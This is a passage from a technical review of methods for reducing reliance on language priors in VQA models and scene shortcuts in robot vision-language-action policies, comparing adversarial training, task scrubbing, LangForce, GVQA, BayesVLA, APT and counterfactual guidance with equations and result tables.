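| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn with adversary and entropy term | 41.17 | 65.49 | 35.48 | 62.75 |

The complete method raised SAN's score by 8.3 points on the shifted test and barely lowered it on the VQA v2 validation questions. On the official VQA v2 test questions, the score fell by 2.3 points. The loss was larger still on the original, more biased dataset, where SAN gained 16.6 points on VQA-CP v1 but lost 3.7 on the ordinary test.

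UpDn's overall gain was small because its accuracy rose by 23 points on yes/no questions but fell by more than 10 on "other" questions, where a model has to name what the image shows. These changes are hard to attribute to better use of the image, and later work questioned yes/no gains on VQA-CP in general.

The adversary at least made the question encoding less useful for answering without the image, as intended. A question-only model given SAN's ordinary question encoding scored 24.8% on the VQA-CP v2 training questions, and one given the altered encoding scored 13.9%.

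### Task scrubbing

For robots, the favoured input is the image. An adversary can't simply stop the image from predicting the movement, because the policy needs the image to find the cup. Task scrubbing, the method of Gerigk and colleagues, has a narrower target, which is the task that the image suggests. A small classifier averages the image features from all the cameras, just before they enter the language model or the action expert, and predicts which task the demonstration belongs to. The loss is

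$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error and $w$ sets its weight. The classifier lowers this error, but the gradient changes sign on its way into the visual part of the network, which therefore learns to raise it. SmolVLA normally keeps its visual encoder frozen, so Gerigk and colleagues added a small trainable adapter for the reversed gradient to act on.

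Both methods train the encoder of the favoured input with a reversed gradient from an adversary. The VQA adversary predicts the output, whereas the robot adversary predicts the task label, which represents the neglected input, the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues credit domain-adversarial training, a general technique for making data from different sources indistinguishable to a model. They don't cite the VQA adversary or any other work on language priors.

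They tested the method on the crossed-cue tasks described earlier, in which the camera viewpoint (in LIBERO) or the background colour (in RoboTwin) was paired with one task during training. Each entry gives the success rate in percent before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | LIBERO, crossed | LIBERO, familiar | RoboTwin, crossed | RoboTwin, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
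| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 | 5 → 86 | 98 → 95 |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 | 0 → 83 | 90 → 89 |
| SmolVLA with a randomly initialised action expert | 4 → 64 | 34 → 66 | 0 → 45 | 95 → 50 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 | not tested | not tested |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 | 0 → 62 | 94 → 85 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 | 0 → 39 | 97 → 57 |

The gains on crossed combinations were large, and the shortcut rate fell to zero for every policy except π0.5. In LIBERO, two of the three π0.5 runs stopped using the shortcut, but the third still used it in about 90% of crossed trials. π0.5 also did much worse on familiar combinations, losing 21 points in LIBERO and 40 in RoboTwin.

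Removing shortcuts cannot explain SmolVLA's improvement, because the policy had taken none in either simulator before scrubbing. Its success on crossed combinations still rose by 63 points in one simulator and 81 in the other, and in LIBERO its success on familiar combinations rose too. Scrubbing may have made the policy less sensitive to viewpoint and background in general, or the added trainable adapter may have helped it fit the task. A run with the adapter but without the reversed gradient would distinguish between these explanations.

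A physical two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or right target. When the colour of the cup and a towel in the background were both correlated with the target side, SmolVLA's success on crossed combinations rose from 47.5% to 92.5%. The version with the older backbone, which had previously taken the shortcut every time, rose from 0% to 100%. Success on familiar combinations fell by only 2.5 points for each version. When only the cup's colour was correlated with the side, crossed success rose from 77.5% to 95% for SmolVLA and from 57.5% to 87.5% for the older-backbone version. These results come from one training run per condition and 40 crossed trials each.

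#### What scrubbing changes inside the network

Despite its name, scrubbing leaves information about the task in the image features. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, but new classifiers that Gerigk and colleagues trained on the finished features could still identify the task. Their explanation is that the features keep changing during training, so the rest of the policy can't rely on them to tell which task it is doing. The instruction stays the same throughout, which makes it easier for the policy to use.

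As evidence for this, they measured how far the policy's internal activations move when only the instruction changes ($S_L$) and when only the visual cue changes ($S_V$), in both cases along the direction that separates the two trained tasks:

$$\text{language share} = \frac{|S_L|}{|S_L| + |S_V|}.$$

A value near 0 means the cue controls the activations, and a value near 1 means the instruction does. The share rose sharply with scrubbing and stayed low without it.

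However, a high language share doesn't guarantee that the robot follows the instruction. Another of their experiments replaced scrubbing with a direct penalty on the attention that the action tokens pay to the image. This raised the language share above 90% in every policy tested. SmolVLA's crossed success reached 67%, close to the 73% with scrubbing, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials and succeeded in only 3%.

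#### Choosing the weight of the adversary

The weight $w$ ranged from 0.175 to 12, depending on the policy and the setting. Gerigk and colleagues chose it with a single training run, looking for a value that reduced the shortcut and raised success on the crossed combinations. They therefore needed the shifted test to tune the method, and they describe choosing the weight from ordinary data alone as an open problem. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had a similar difficulty because VQA-CP has no validation set, so they tried a small range of weights and reported the best. Their weights also depended strongly on the model, with a $\lambda_Q$ of 0.15 for SAN and 0.005 for UpDn.

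A user who doesn't know which correlation will break can't tune either method this way. Task scrubbing also needs a task label for every demonstration, and Gerigk and colleagues tested it only with pairs of tasks. With a hundred tasks, the policy has good reason to use the image to rule out impossible ones, such as opening a drawer when there is none. It is unclear how much of that information the policy could lose without harm.

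### Pairing the model with one that guesses

In 2019, Cadene and colleagues introduced RUBi and Clark and colleagues introduced Learned-Mixin. Both VQA methods change how much each training example counts and leave the question encoding unchanged. During training, they combine the main model's prediction with one based on the question alone and calculate the loss on the combination. At test time, they use only the main model.

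Learned-Mixin combines the two as probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(\log p + g \log b\big).$$

Here $p$ is the main model's distribution over answers, $b$ is the distribution guessed from the question, and $g$ is a weight the model learns to set for each example. With $g = 1$, the formula multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. Setting $g = 0$ gives ordinary training. Training could weaken the correction by making $g$ small, so one version adds a penalty that discourages small values of $g$.

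Suppose a training set contains ten questions about the colour of a banana, nine answered "yellow" and one answered "green". The guess from the question is 90% yellow and 10% green. The main model hasn't learned anything yet and gives each answer 50%. With $g = 1$, the combined prediction is still 90% yellow and 10% green.

| Photograph | Loss, main model alone | Loss, combined | Push on the correct score, alone | Push, combined |
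|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Green banana | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each example pushes the main model towards the correct answer by the size of the gradient on that answer's score, which is 1 minus the probability the answer already has. In ordinary training, where "yellow" and "green" each start at 0.5, the nine yellow bananas push towards "yellow" by a total of $9 \times 0.5 = 4.5$, and the green one pushes back by 0.5. The easiest way to lower the loss is therefore to answer "yellow" to every question about bananas. The combined prediction already gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1, so the pushes are $9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$ and $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$, and they cancel. Raising the score for "yellow" on every banana no longer lowers the loss, and the main model can improve only by using differences between the photographs.

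RUBi uses the question to produce a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each answer, then multiplies the main model's scores by these values. If the main model gives yellow and green a score of 2 each, and the multipliers are 0.9 for yellow and 0.1 for green, the scores become 1.8 and 0.2, and "yellow" gets a probability of 83%. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18 for a yellow banana and rises to 1.78 for a green one. As in Learned-Mixin, the main model learns little from examples whose answer can be guessed from the question alone.

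The example also shows why such a method may lower accuracy on an ordinary test. Once the guess is dropped, the main model no longer has a basis for favouring "yellow" for a banana in bad light, even though nine in ten bananas in the data are yellow.

### LangForce's two branches

LangForce, the robot method of Lian and colleagues, also trains a vision-only predictor beside one with both inputs. It adds 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, to the backbone's input and passes only the backbone's output for these tokens to the action expert. A token in this backbone can draw only on tokens that come before it, so the order of the sequence determines what the queries contain:

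- In the vision-only branch, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries can draw on the image but not on the instruction.
- In the full branch, the order is image, instruction, queries. The queries can draw on both, and only this branch runs on the robot.

The two branches share the backbone and the action expert. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vision}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}},$$

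with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{vision}}$ are the flow-matching losses of the two branches on the demonstrated movement. The gradient of the vision-only loss stops at the queries, so it trains the action expert but not the backbone. Lian and colleagues do this to keep the backbone from learning the scene shortcut.

LangForce adds the losses of its two branches but, unlike the VQA methods, never combines their predictions. In the banana example, the guess from the question already accounts for most of the answer "yellow", so the main model gains little by learning the same guess. In LangForce, the vision-only branch doesn't change the full branch's action loss. A full branch that ignores the instruction and predicts the usual movement therefore gets the same low loss as in ordinary training, and only the third term can penalise this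 shortcut.

#### What the likelihood-ratio term can add

Lian and colleagues want the third term to reward movements that depend on the instruction. They start from Bayes' rule, as given earlier, and take the logarithm of the factor by which the instruction changes the probability of a movement:

$$\log \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}.$$

This quantity is large when the movement $a$ makes it much easier to tell which instruction the robot received, as when the robot reaches for the Sprite on the table with three drinks. Its average over the data is the conditional mutual information used earlier to explain why training permits the shortcut.

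To calculate the term, they replace the movement with the output of the queries in the vision-only branch, $\mathbf{H}^{\text{prior}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}} = \log p(\ell \mid v, \mathbf{H}^{\text{prior}}) - \text{sg}\big(\log p(\ell \mid v)\big).$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that the second part affects the value of the term but not the training. Lian and colleagues argue that the queries carry information about the movement. But in this branch the backbone computes them from the image alone. Anyone who has the image already has everything that $\mathbf{H}^{\text{prior}}$ could contain, so for an ideal predictor

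$$p(\ell \mid v, \mathbf{H}^{\text{prior}}) = p(\ell \mid v),$$

and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}$ is zero. On the table with three drinks, the queries come out the same whether the user asked for the Coke or the Sprite. Neither the demonstrated movement nor the one predicted by the full branch appears anywhere in the term, so it can't reward a movement for revealing the instruction.

Since the second part has no gradient, the term trains the network to predict the instruction from the image through the queries. This could still help by teaching the queries, which the full branch also uses, to collect details that suggest possible tasks, such as which objects are present. It could also preserve the backbone's ability to produce text. But the scene shortcut also requires a policy to predict the instruction from the scene.

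In a control experiment, Lian and colleagues trained the standard policy to predict the instruction directly from the image, which they warn "can sharpen the vision shortcut". The resulting model answered a question about LLMs with an instruction to pick up broccoli. LangForce still gave sensible replies to text questions, while the standard policy produced repetitive gibberish. The difference may arise because LangForce learns to predict instructions only after the query tokens, which ordinary text prompts don't contain.

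#### The measured gains

Lian and colleagues tested several versions in SimplerEnv, the simulator that looks different from their training footage. The figures are average success rates across four tasks, in percent.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard policy | 55.2 |
| Standard policy that also predicts the instruction from the image | 56.9 |
| Queries, one branch | 57.5 |
| Two branches, without the likelihood-ratio term | 61.3 |
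| Likelihood-ratio term, without the vision-only action loss | 63.3 |
| Complete LangForce | 66.5 |

LangForce's headline gain over the standard policy is 11.3 points, from 55.2% to 66.5%. The 55.2% figure is the less certain of the two. Lian and colleagues took their baseline scores from earlier publications, and the standard policy's four task scores are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 trials per task, or 96 in total. An average over 96 trials has a standard error of nearly 5 points. LangForce had 480 trials per task. The version with queries and one branch is a safer baseline, and LangForce's gain over it is 9 points.

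The likelihood-ratio term accounts for about 5 of those points, since success rises from 61.3% to 66.5% when $\beta$ goes from 0 to 0.1. It falls back to 61.6% when $\beta$ is 0.3. There are too many trials for chance variation among them to explain a 5-point gain, but variation between training runs might. If the gain is real, it more likely comes from the benefits to the queries and the backbone than from a reward for following the instruction. SimplerEnv is also a poor test of instruction following, because its four tasks involve different objects, such as a carrot and a plate or an eggplant and a basket, and none gives the robot a choice between two instructions in one scene.

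On the ordinary LIBERO benchmark, LangForce averaged 98.4% and the standard policy 96.5%, so LangForce did no worse on familiar tasks. In RoboCasa, it succeeded in 52.6% of trials and the standard policy in 47.8%. The results by type of task don't fit well with the idea that LangForce helps by making the policy use the instruction more. The instruction mattered most in the four tasks that move something from a plate, where the standard policy succeeded in 58.5% of trials and the policy without language in 42.0%, but LangForce also scored 58.5%. In the tasks that move something from a tray, the policy without language did better than the standard one, so the instruction can't have mattered much, yet LangForce gained 8 points.

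Lian and colleagues also tested LangForce on a physical arm. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, against 71 for the standard policy. The training data were already balanced, so the scene didn't reveal which vegetable the user wanted, and the method seems to help with something besides the shortcut. In another test, they trained with green, blue and yellow blocks and asked for a red one. LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the standard policy in 2.

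The best evidence that LangForce changes how a policy uses instructions comes from another group's paper, *APT*. Xu and colleagues tested LangForce on two variations from the benchmark LIBERO-PRO. One names a different object in a familiar scene, and the other keeps the instruction but swaps the objects' positions. Averaged over the four suites, LangForce succeeded in 21% of trials when the instruction named a different object, compared with 1% for π0.5. When the objects were swapped, it succeeded in 7%, compared with 21% for π0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce ties the movement so closely to the words that the policy makes too little use of the image. The two policies also differ in their backbones and training data, so the comparison can't show that LangForce's loss caused either difference.

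Lian and colleagues cite no work on language priors in VQA, but their method resembles RUBi and Learned-Mixin up to the point where those methods combine the two predictions.

### Separate parts for seeing and choosing

A third approach builds the separation into the network. GVQA, the model that Agrawal and colleagues proposed together with VQA-CP, answers "What color is the plate?" in four steps:

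1. A simple rule removes the opening words, which leaves "plate".
2. An attention module uses the remaining words to find the plate in the photograph. About 2,000 small classifiers then report which concepts they recognise there, such as "plate", "white" and "round".
3. Another part receives the whole question and predicts what kind of answer it needs, in this case a colour.
4. The last part returns the recognised concept of that kind, "white".

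For a yes/no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", GVQA extracts the concept "shorts" from the question and checks whether the classifiers found it on the person.

GVQA's classifiers never receive the words "What color is the", so they can't learn that the answer to questions with that opening is usually "white". This is the kind of prior that VQA-CP changes between training and test. GVQA offers less protection against a prior tied to the object. If nearly all bananas in training are yellow, the classifier for "yellow" could learn to respond to the shape of a banana, even without the opening words.

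GVQA scored about 6 points higher than SAN on VQA-CP v2 but about 4 points lower on VQA v2. On VQA-CP v1, it scored 39.2% against SAN's 26.9%, and on VQA v1, 51.1% against 55.9%. Its accuracy fell most on questions about things like colours and objects. On these questions in VQA v2, it scored 34.7%, between 9 and 13 points below SAN, depending on the SAN implementation. SAN trained with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' adversary scored slightly higher than GVQA on VQA-CP v2 and lost much less accuracy on VQA v2. The adversary also needed no new architecture, whereas GVQA has several parts that must be trained in sequence.

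#### First what is possible, then what was asked

Xu and colleagues divided a robot policy in a similar way in their 2025 paper. Their policy, BayesVLA, starts from

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) \propto \pi^p(a \mid v)\, L(\ell \mid v, a).$$

The prior $\pi^p$ proposes movements that are possible in the scene, and the likelihood $L$ measures how well each one fits the instruction. GVQA's classifiers similarly list what is in the photograph, and the question then determines which item on the list is the answer. Neither BayesVLA nor *APT* mentions VQA in its review of earlier work.

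BayesVLA uses different networks before and after the gripper touches an object. Before contact, an existing model called AnyGrasp proposes ways to grasp the objects in view. A second network then gives each grasp a probability based on the instruction and the image, using features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The robot carries out the selected grasp. No comparable model existed for the movements that follow, such as placing or pouring, so Xu and colleagues trained their own movement generator on half of the demonstrations, without instructions. They then froze most of it, added new layers that receive the instruction, and trained these on the other half.

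They argue that the second stage has to use language, because the vision-only solution is already in place and the instruction is the only remaining way to lower the loss. This is too strong, since the new layers also receive image features and could learn which object people usually picked up in a given scene. Freezing part of the network also doesn't change the data, so the instruction can still lower the loss only slightly. The results on LIBERO-Object are consistent with this. BayesVLA succeeded in 99% of ordinary trials but only 10% of trials where the instruction named a different object. π0.5 succeeded in 98% and 1%, respectively.

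BayesVLA did much better on a pick-and-place benchmark that Xu and colleagues built and reused in *APT*. The benchmark has 10,000 demonstrations, and the target is chosen at random from four objects. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Policy | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, measured in 2025 | 48 | 38 | 40 | 32 |
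| BayesVLA, measured in 2025 | 84 | 56 | 60 | 46 |
| π0.5, measured in 2026 | 84 | 70 | 86 | 50 |
| APT's design without the first stage | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| APT with both stages | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

In the 2025 paper, BayesVLA leads π0.5 by 14 to 36 points. In the 2026 paper, π0.5 matches or exceeds BayesVLA's earlier scores in every column. If both papers used the same benchmark, much of the earlier lead probably came from a poorly trained π0.5. An ablation also suggests that two-stage training explains only part of BayesVLA's success. When Xu and colleagues trained the movement generator in a single stage, the score with new containers fell from 60% to 48%, but the scores with familiar objects and with new objects and surroundings stayed the same.

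#### APT's joint second stage

APT keeps the idea of learning movements before instructions but drops AnyGrasp and the division at the moment of contact. In the first stage, an action expert with half its final number of layers learns from images and movements while the backbone stays frozen. Xu and colleagues then insert a new layer after each existing one, let the instruction in, and train on all the data. Unlike in BayesVLA, the layers from the first stage can continue to change. The backbone's features enter each layer through a learned gate,

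$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{in}}^{(i+1)} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{out}}^{(i)} + \sigma(w_i)\,\phi_i(v, \ell),$$

where $\phi_i$ stands for the features from one layer of the backbone and $\sigma(w_i)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of them to add.

The last two rows of the table show the same design with and without the first stage. The first stage added 10 points with familiar objects, where the robot still had to pick the right one of four, and 24 to 28 points in the other three columns. This is better evidence than BayesVLA's lead over π0.5, because both rows come from one paper and one architecture, and performance on the familiar objects also improved.

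On LIBERO-PRO, APT succeeded in 28% of trials with a changed task and 27% of trials with moved objects, averaged over the four suites. LangForce had scored 21% and 7% respectively. APT improved on both variations but still failed in nearly three quarters of the trials.

APT's success weighs somewhat against the idea that training should penalise a vision-only solution, because its first stage deliberately trains one. APT also has no adversary and no term that rewards dependence on the instruction. A policy that can already move well may have less left to learn from the image in the second stage, so more of what it still has to learn depends on the instruction. Alternatively, the first stage may mostly improve the movements. Either explanation could account for the large gain with new containers, because success there requires both choosing the right container and reaching it.

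#### Pretraining without images

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and remove the image. They cut existing demonstrations into short movements and describe each one in simple terms, such as lifting an object or moving it to the left. This gave them 33,000 pairs of descriptions and movements. The policy learns to produce each movement from its description and the robot's joint positions, without camera images. It learns to use the cameras from ordinary demonstrations, which are either introduced afterwards or mixed with the pairs during training.

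Lin and colleagues motivate their method with a test of a policy trained in the usual way on short movements. With the usual image, the policy moved in the instructed direction in 98 of 100 cases. With the image removed, it did so in 63, although the unfamiliar blank input may account for some of this drop. When they kept the instruction but substituted an image from a movement in the opposite direction, the policy followed the instruction in only 35 cases. A policy choosing directions at random would have been right about half the time, so the substituted image was drawing the movement away from the instructed direction.

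With mixed pretraining, Lin and colleagues' policy, which has about 1 billion parameters, succeeded in 87.5% of trials on MetaWorld, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and 96.3% on LIBERO, compared with 69.7% and 92.9% without any pretraining. On a physical robot, success rose from 38.3% to 83.3%. Part of these gains must come from having any pretraining at all, so the more relevant comparison is with pretraining on ordinary demonstrations. Lin and colleagues report that pretraining on the descriptions and movements alone led to better policies than this. However, a policy can score well on LIBERO without using the instruction, so the 3.4-point gain there is weak evidence that the robot follows it.

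## Subtracting the single-input prediction at run time

RUBi and Learned-Mixin train with a question-only model and discard it before testing. Another option is to keep the single-input prediction and subtract it from the full prediction every time the model runs. This requires estimating the answer a VQA model would give from the question alone, or the action a robot policy would take without an instruction.

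### Subtracting the effect of the question

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, object to discarding the question-only model because part of the language prior is useful. "What color is the banana?" makes "yellow" likely, which can mislead a model, but it also rules out "yes" and "seven". Their method, CF-VQA, trains three branches together. One scores each answer from the question ($z_q$), one from the image ($z_v$) and one from both ($z_k$). In the version that did best on VQA-CP, the combined score is

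$$h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = \log \sigma(z_q + z_v + z_k),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The subtraction uses three quantities from causal inference, the study of what would have happened under other conditions:

- The total effect is how much an answer's score rises when the model gets the question and the image, compared with getting neither.
- The natural direct effect is how much the score rises when only the question branch gets its input and the other two are blocked.
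- The total indirect effect (TIE) is the total effect minus the natural direct effect.

The model gives the answer with the largest TIE, which works out as

$$\text{TIE} = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) - h(z_q, c, c).$$

The constant $c$ replaces the missing output of a blocked branch. It is the same for every answer, which is equivalent to a uniform guess.

If $h$ only added the three scores, $z_q$ would cancel and the subtraction would discard the question branch. The question still matters because $\log \sigma$ flattens out at high scores, but not always in the way Niu and colleagues intend. Suppose that $c = 0$ and the image supports "yellow" and "green" equally, with $z_v + z_k = 2$ for both. If the question gives "yellow" a score of 3 and "green" a score of 0, the TIE is 0.04 for "yellow" and 0.57 for "green". The formula can therefore favour whichever of the answers supported by the image the question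 makes less likely.

The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP v2 in percent, using S-MRL, a VQA model that combines the question with each region of the photograph.

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 |
| RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 |
| Three branches, only $z_k$ used in the test | 48.27 | 74.60 | 20.96 | 41.96 |
| CF-VQA | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |

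The last two rows use the same training method, so the subtraction itself added 6.8 points. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 63.1% with S-MRL to 60.9% with CF-VQA. With UpDn as the base model, CF-VQA scored 53.6% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 39.7% for UpDn alone, and VQA v2 accuracy stayed at 63.5%.

Most of the improvement came from yes/no questions, and it may not reflect better use of the image. Niu and colleagues tested CF-VQA on held-out questions whose answers are distributed as in the training set. It answered 66.2% of the yes/no questions there correctly, 24 points fewer than on the shifted test. A model that relied on the image should do about equally well on both. The subtraction seems to push the model towards the answer that was rarer in training, which is more often correct on the shifted test. A variant with a different formula for $h$ and UpDn as its base model doesn't show this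 drop (79.1% on the held-out questions and 74.8% on the shifted test), but it gained less overall, scoring 49.7%.

The method's accuracy also depends heavily on what replaces a missing input. When Niu and colleagues let the model learn a separate constant for each answer, accuracy on VQA-CP v2 fell from 55.1% to 27.5%, well below that of unmodified S-MRL. Constants based on how common each answer was in training gave 38.1%.

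### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues apply a similar subtraction to robot movements. They cite the 2021 conference version of *Counterfactual VQA*, but as an example of "training-time regularization", although its distinctive step takes place at test time. They name classifier-free guidance as their inspiration. This technique from image generation computes an output with and without the text prompt and exaggerates the difference. Their version, counterfactual action guidance (CAG), is

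$$a = a_v + w\,(a_{vl} - a_v),$$

where $a_v$ is the movement predicted from the images alone and $a_{vl}$ the one predicted from the images and the instruction. With $w = 1$, the robot does what the ordinary policy predicts. A larger $w$ moves it further in the direction in which the instruction changed the prediction.

Suppose that the familiar can is 10 cm to the left of the gripper and the requested one is straight ahead, at 0 cm. Without an instruction, the policy moves to $a_v = -10$ cm. With the instruction, it moves to $a_{vl} = -4$ cm, between the two cans. Guidance then gives

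$$-10 + 1.5 \times 6 = -1 \text{ cm} \quad (w = 1.5), \qquad -10 + 3 \times 6 = +8 \text{ cm} \quad (w = 3).$$

The smaller value nearly corrects the error, and the larger one sends the gripper well past the requested can. The ideal value here is about 1.67, but it depends on how strongly the policy already responds to the instruction. If the ordinary policy had sent the gripper straight to the requested can, $w = 1.5$ would have moved it 5 cm too far. The robot takes new pictures after each chunk, so it may be able to recover from an overshoot.

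Fang and colleagues chose $w = 1.5$ for π0 and π0.5 and $w = 3$ for OpenVLA-OFT because these values gave the best manipulation results. They tested two ways to get $a_v$. The training-free variant runs the same policy again with an empty instruction, and the vision-action variant uses a separate policy fine-tuned without instructions. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO-CF suites, in percent.

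| Policy | Guidance | Touched the named object | Completed the named task | Completed the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Training-free | 5.8 | 0.9 | 76.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Vision-action | 11.3 | 2.1 | 41.0 |
| π0 | None | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0 | Training-free | 31.9 | 9.6 | 27.6 |
| π0 | Vision-action | 37.3 | 10.4 | 25.8 |
| π0.5 | None | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
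| π0.5 | Training-free | 40.5 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| π0.5 | Vision-action | 46.3 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

Guidance reduces completion of the old task much more than it increases completion of the task named in the instruction. With the vision-action variant, π0.5 completed the old task 24.7 points less often and the named task 8.5 points more often. OpenVLA-OFT completed the old task 37.6 points less often and the named task only 1.7 points more often. Many trials therefore went from completing the wrong task to completing neither.

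The vision-action variant raised grounding more for all three policies, probably because an empty instruction disturbs a policy trained with instructions. The difference $a_{vl} - a_v$ would then include that disturbance as well as the effect of the words' meaning, and guidance would amplify both.

#### Results on a physical robot

Fang and colleagues tested the vision-action variant with π0.5 in six scenes, with three instructions per scene and ten trials per instruction. Grounding rose by 9.4 percentage points, and successes rose by 17.2 points, from 94 to 125 out of 180 trials. Of the 31 additional successes, 11 came from the scene in which the robot had to stack a cup, put it on a plate or put it in a basket. Guidance helped less in the scene with three identical cups. When told to take the left or right cup, the robot still went for the middle one in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 15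 without guidance.

Success rose more than grounding, which is surprising because guidance is supposed to help the robot choose the right target. Success rose even for the Sprite, which the robot went for in all ten trials both with and without guidance. It picked the Sprite up eight times with guidance and six times without, but with so few trials, that difference could easily be chance.

The extra prediction takes time and memory. Computing a chunk took 80 ms without guidance, 127 ms with the training-free variant and 133 ms with the vision-action variant. The vision-action variant also raised memory use from 8.5 to 16.5 GB because it keeps a second policy loaded. Training that policy for LIBERO took about three hours on eight H100 GPUs.

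#### What the policy must already be able to do

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill the policy lacks. If the robot has never learned to pour, exaggerating its response to "pour" won't produce the right wrist motion. The policy must also respond to the instruction at least slightly in the right direction. If $a_{vl}$ equals $a_v$, the difference is zero and no value of $w$ has any effect.

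They also combined guidance with the additional demonstrations described earlier. These are the total successes in 40 trials across four neglected tasks.

| Demonstrations per neglected task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 |
| One | 8 | 20 |
| Two | 22 | 30 |

Without demonstrations of the neglected tasks, all eight successes with guidance came from putting the cup on the plate. The robot never succeeded with the left cup, the right cup or the basket. Lack of skill may explain the failures with the basket, but with the left and right cups, the robot's response to the instruction was probably too weak for guidance to amplify. With only one demonstration per task, guidance more than doubled the number of successes.

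#### Instruction dropout and familiar tasks

Developers usually prepare a network for classifier-free guidance by hiding the prompt in a random share of the training examples, so that it learns to predict both with and without the prompt. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 this way and used it for both predictions. On CF-Spatial, grounding fell from 39.3% for the ordinary policy to 9.5%, and success fell from 24.4% to 3.7%. The robot completed the old training task in 86.5% of trials.

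Fang and colleagues attribute the lower performance to dropout, which they say weakens the policy's dependence on language. Unlike an image generator, which can't infer a hidden prompt, a robot policy can often infer a hidden instruction from the scene, so each example with the instruction hidden trains it to act on the scene alone. They don't report how the dropout-trained policy performs without guidance, which would show whether the training or the guidance was responsible.

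*Habilis-β* (2026), which describes a robot policy trained with this kind of dropout, warns that a large $w$ can cause "overly aggressive motion". Its remedy is to rescale the guided prediction to the size of the ordinary one:

$$v_{\text{rescaled}} = v_{\text{guided}} \cdot \frac{\lVert v_{\text{ordinary}} \rVert}{\lVert v_{\text{guided}} \rVert}.$$

*Habilis-β* applies this rescaling to the vector field $v$ that turns noise into a movement. In the can example, the ordinary movement is 4 cm, so rescaling would reduce the overshoot from +8 to +4 cm, but it would also turn the useful correction of −1 cm back into −4 cm. With many dimensions, rescaling can preserve a new direction, but it sets the size of the movement without regard to where the target is.

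Guidance can also harm tasks that the policy already does well. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the training-free variant on π0.5 with $w = 1.5$. Average success fell from 96.7% to 87.7% on the ordinary LIBERO suites, but rose from 12.3% to 17.9% on three of the four LIBERO-CF suites, which supports the gain that Fang and colleagues reported. Fang and colleagues found no loss on familiar tasks with their physical robot, but they used the vision-action variant in those tests. Zhang, Li and colleagues also propose pathway-separated guidance, which divides the effect of the instruction into two parts and adjusts them separately.

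### Residual steering

A month before Fang and colleagues, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, published a method with almost the same formula. Later papers call it RSS, for Residual Semantic Steering. It combines training on paraphrased instructions with a run-time correction to the score $s$ of each possible action:

$$\tilde{s}(a) = s(a \mid v, \varnothing) + \gamma\,\big[s(a \mid v, \ell) - s(a \mid v, \varnothing)\big].$$

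Here $\varnothing$ is an empty instruction, and $\gamma$ corresponds to $w$. Zhan and colleagues call classifier-free guidance a "quality booster" and their own method a "bias suppressor", but they acknowledge that the mechanics are similar.

#### Scores and distances

Applying this formula to scores is safer than applying it to movements. Suppose that a policy without an instruction gives the Coke a probability of 90% and the Sprite 10%, and that the instruction to take the Sprite changes this to 60% and 40%. If the scores are log-probabilities, the corrected probability of each can is proportional to

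$$p(a \mid v)\left(\frac{p(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The Sprite's probability rises to 62% with $\gamma = 1.5$ and to 96% with $\gamma = 3$. A larger $\gamma$ makes the choice more certain but can't send the gripper to a place where there is no can. CF-VQA is limited in the same way, because it always returns an answer from its fixed list. CAG extrapolates the movement itself, so it may produce a movement that differs from both predictions and appears in no demonstration.

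Zhan and colleagues write their method in terms of scores but test it on π0 and π0.5, which generate continuous movements without scoring a list of candidates. So the protection in the can example doesn't apply directly to their robots.

Their theoretical argument also leaves out the interaction between image and instruction, which a robot needs to reach for an object's current position. They assume this interaction is negligible and approximate the score as one term for the image plus another for the instruction. Under that approximation, "pick up the Sprite" would favour the same movements wherever the can was.

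#### A gain that steering can't explain

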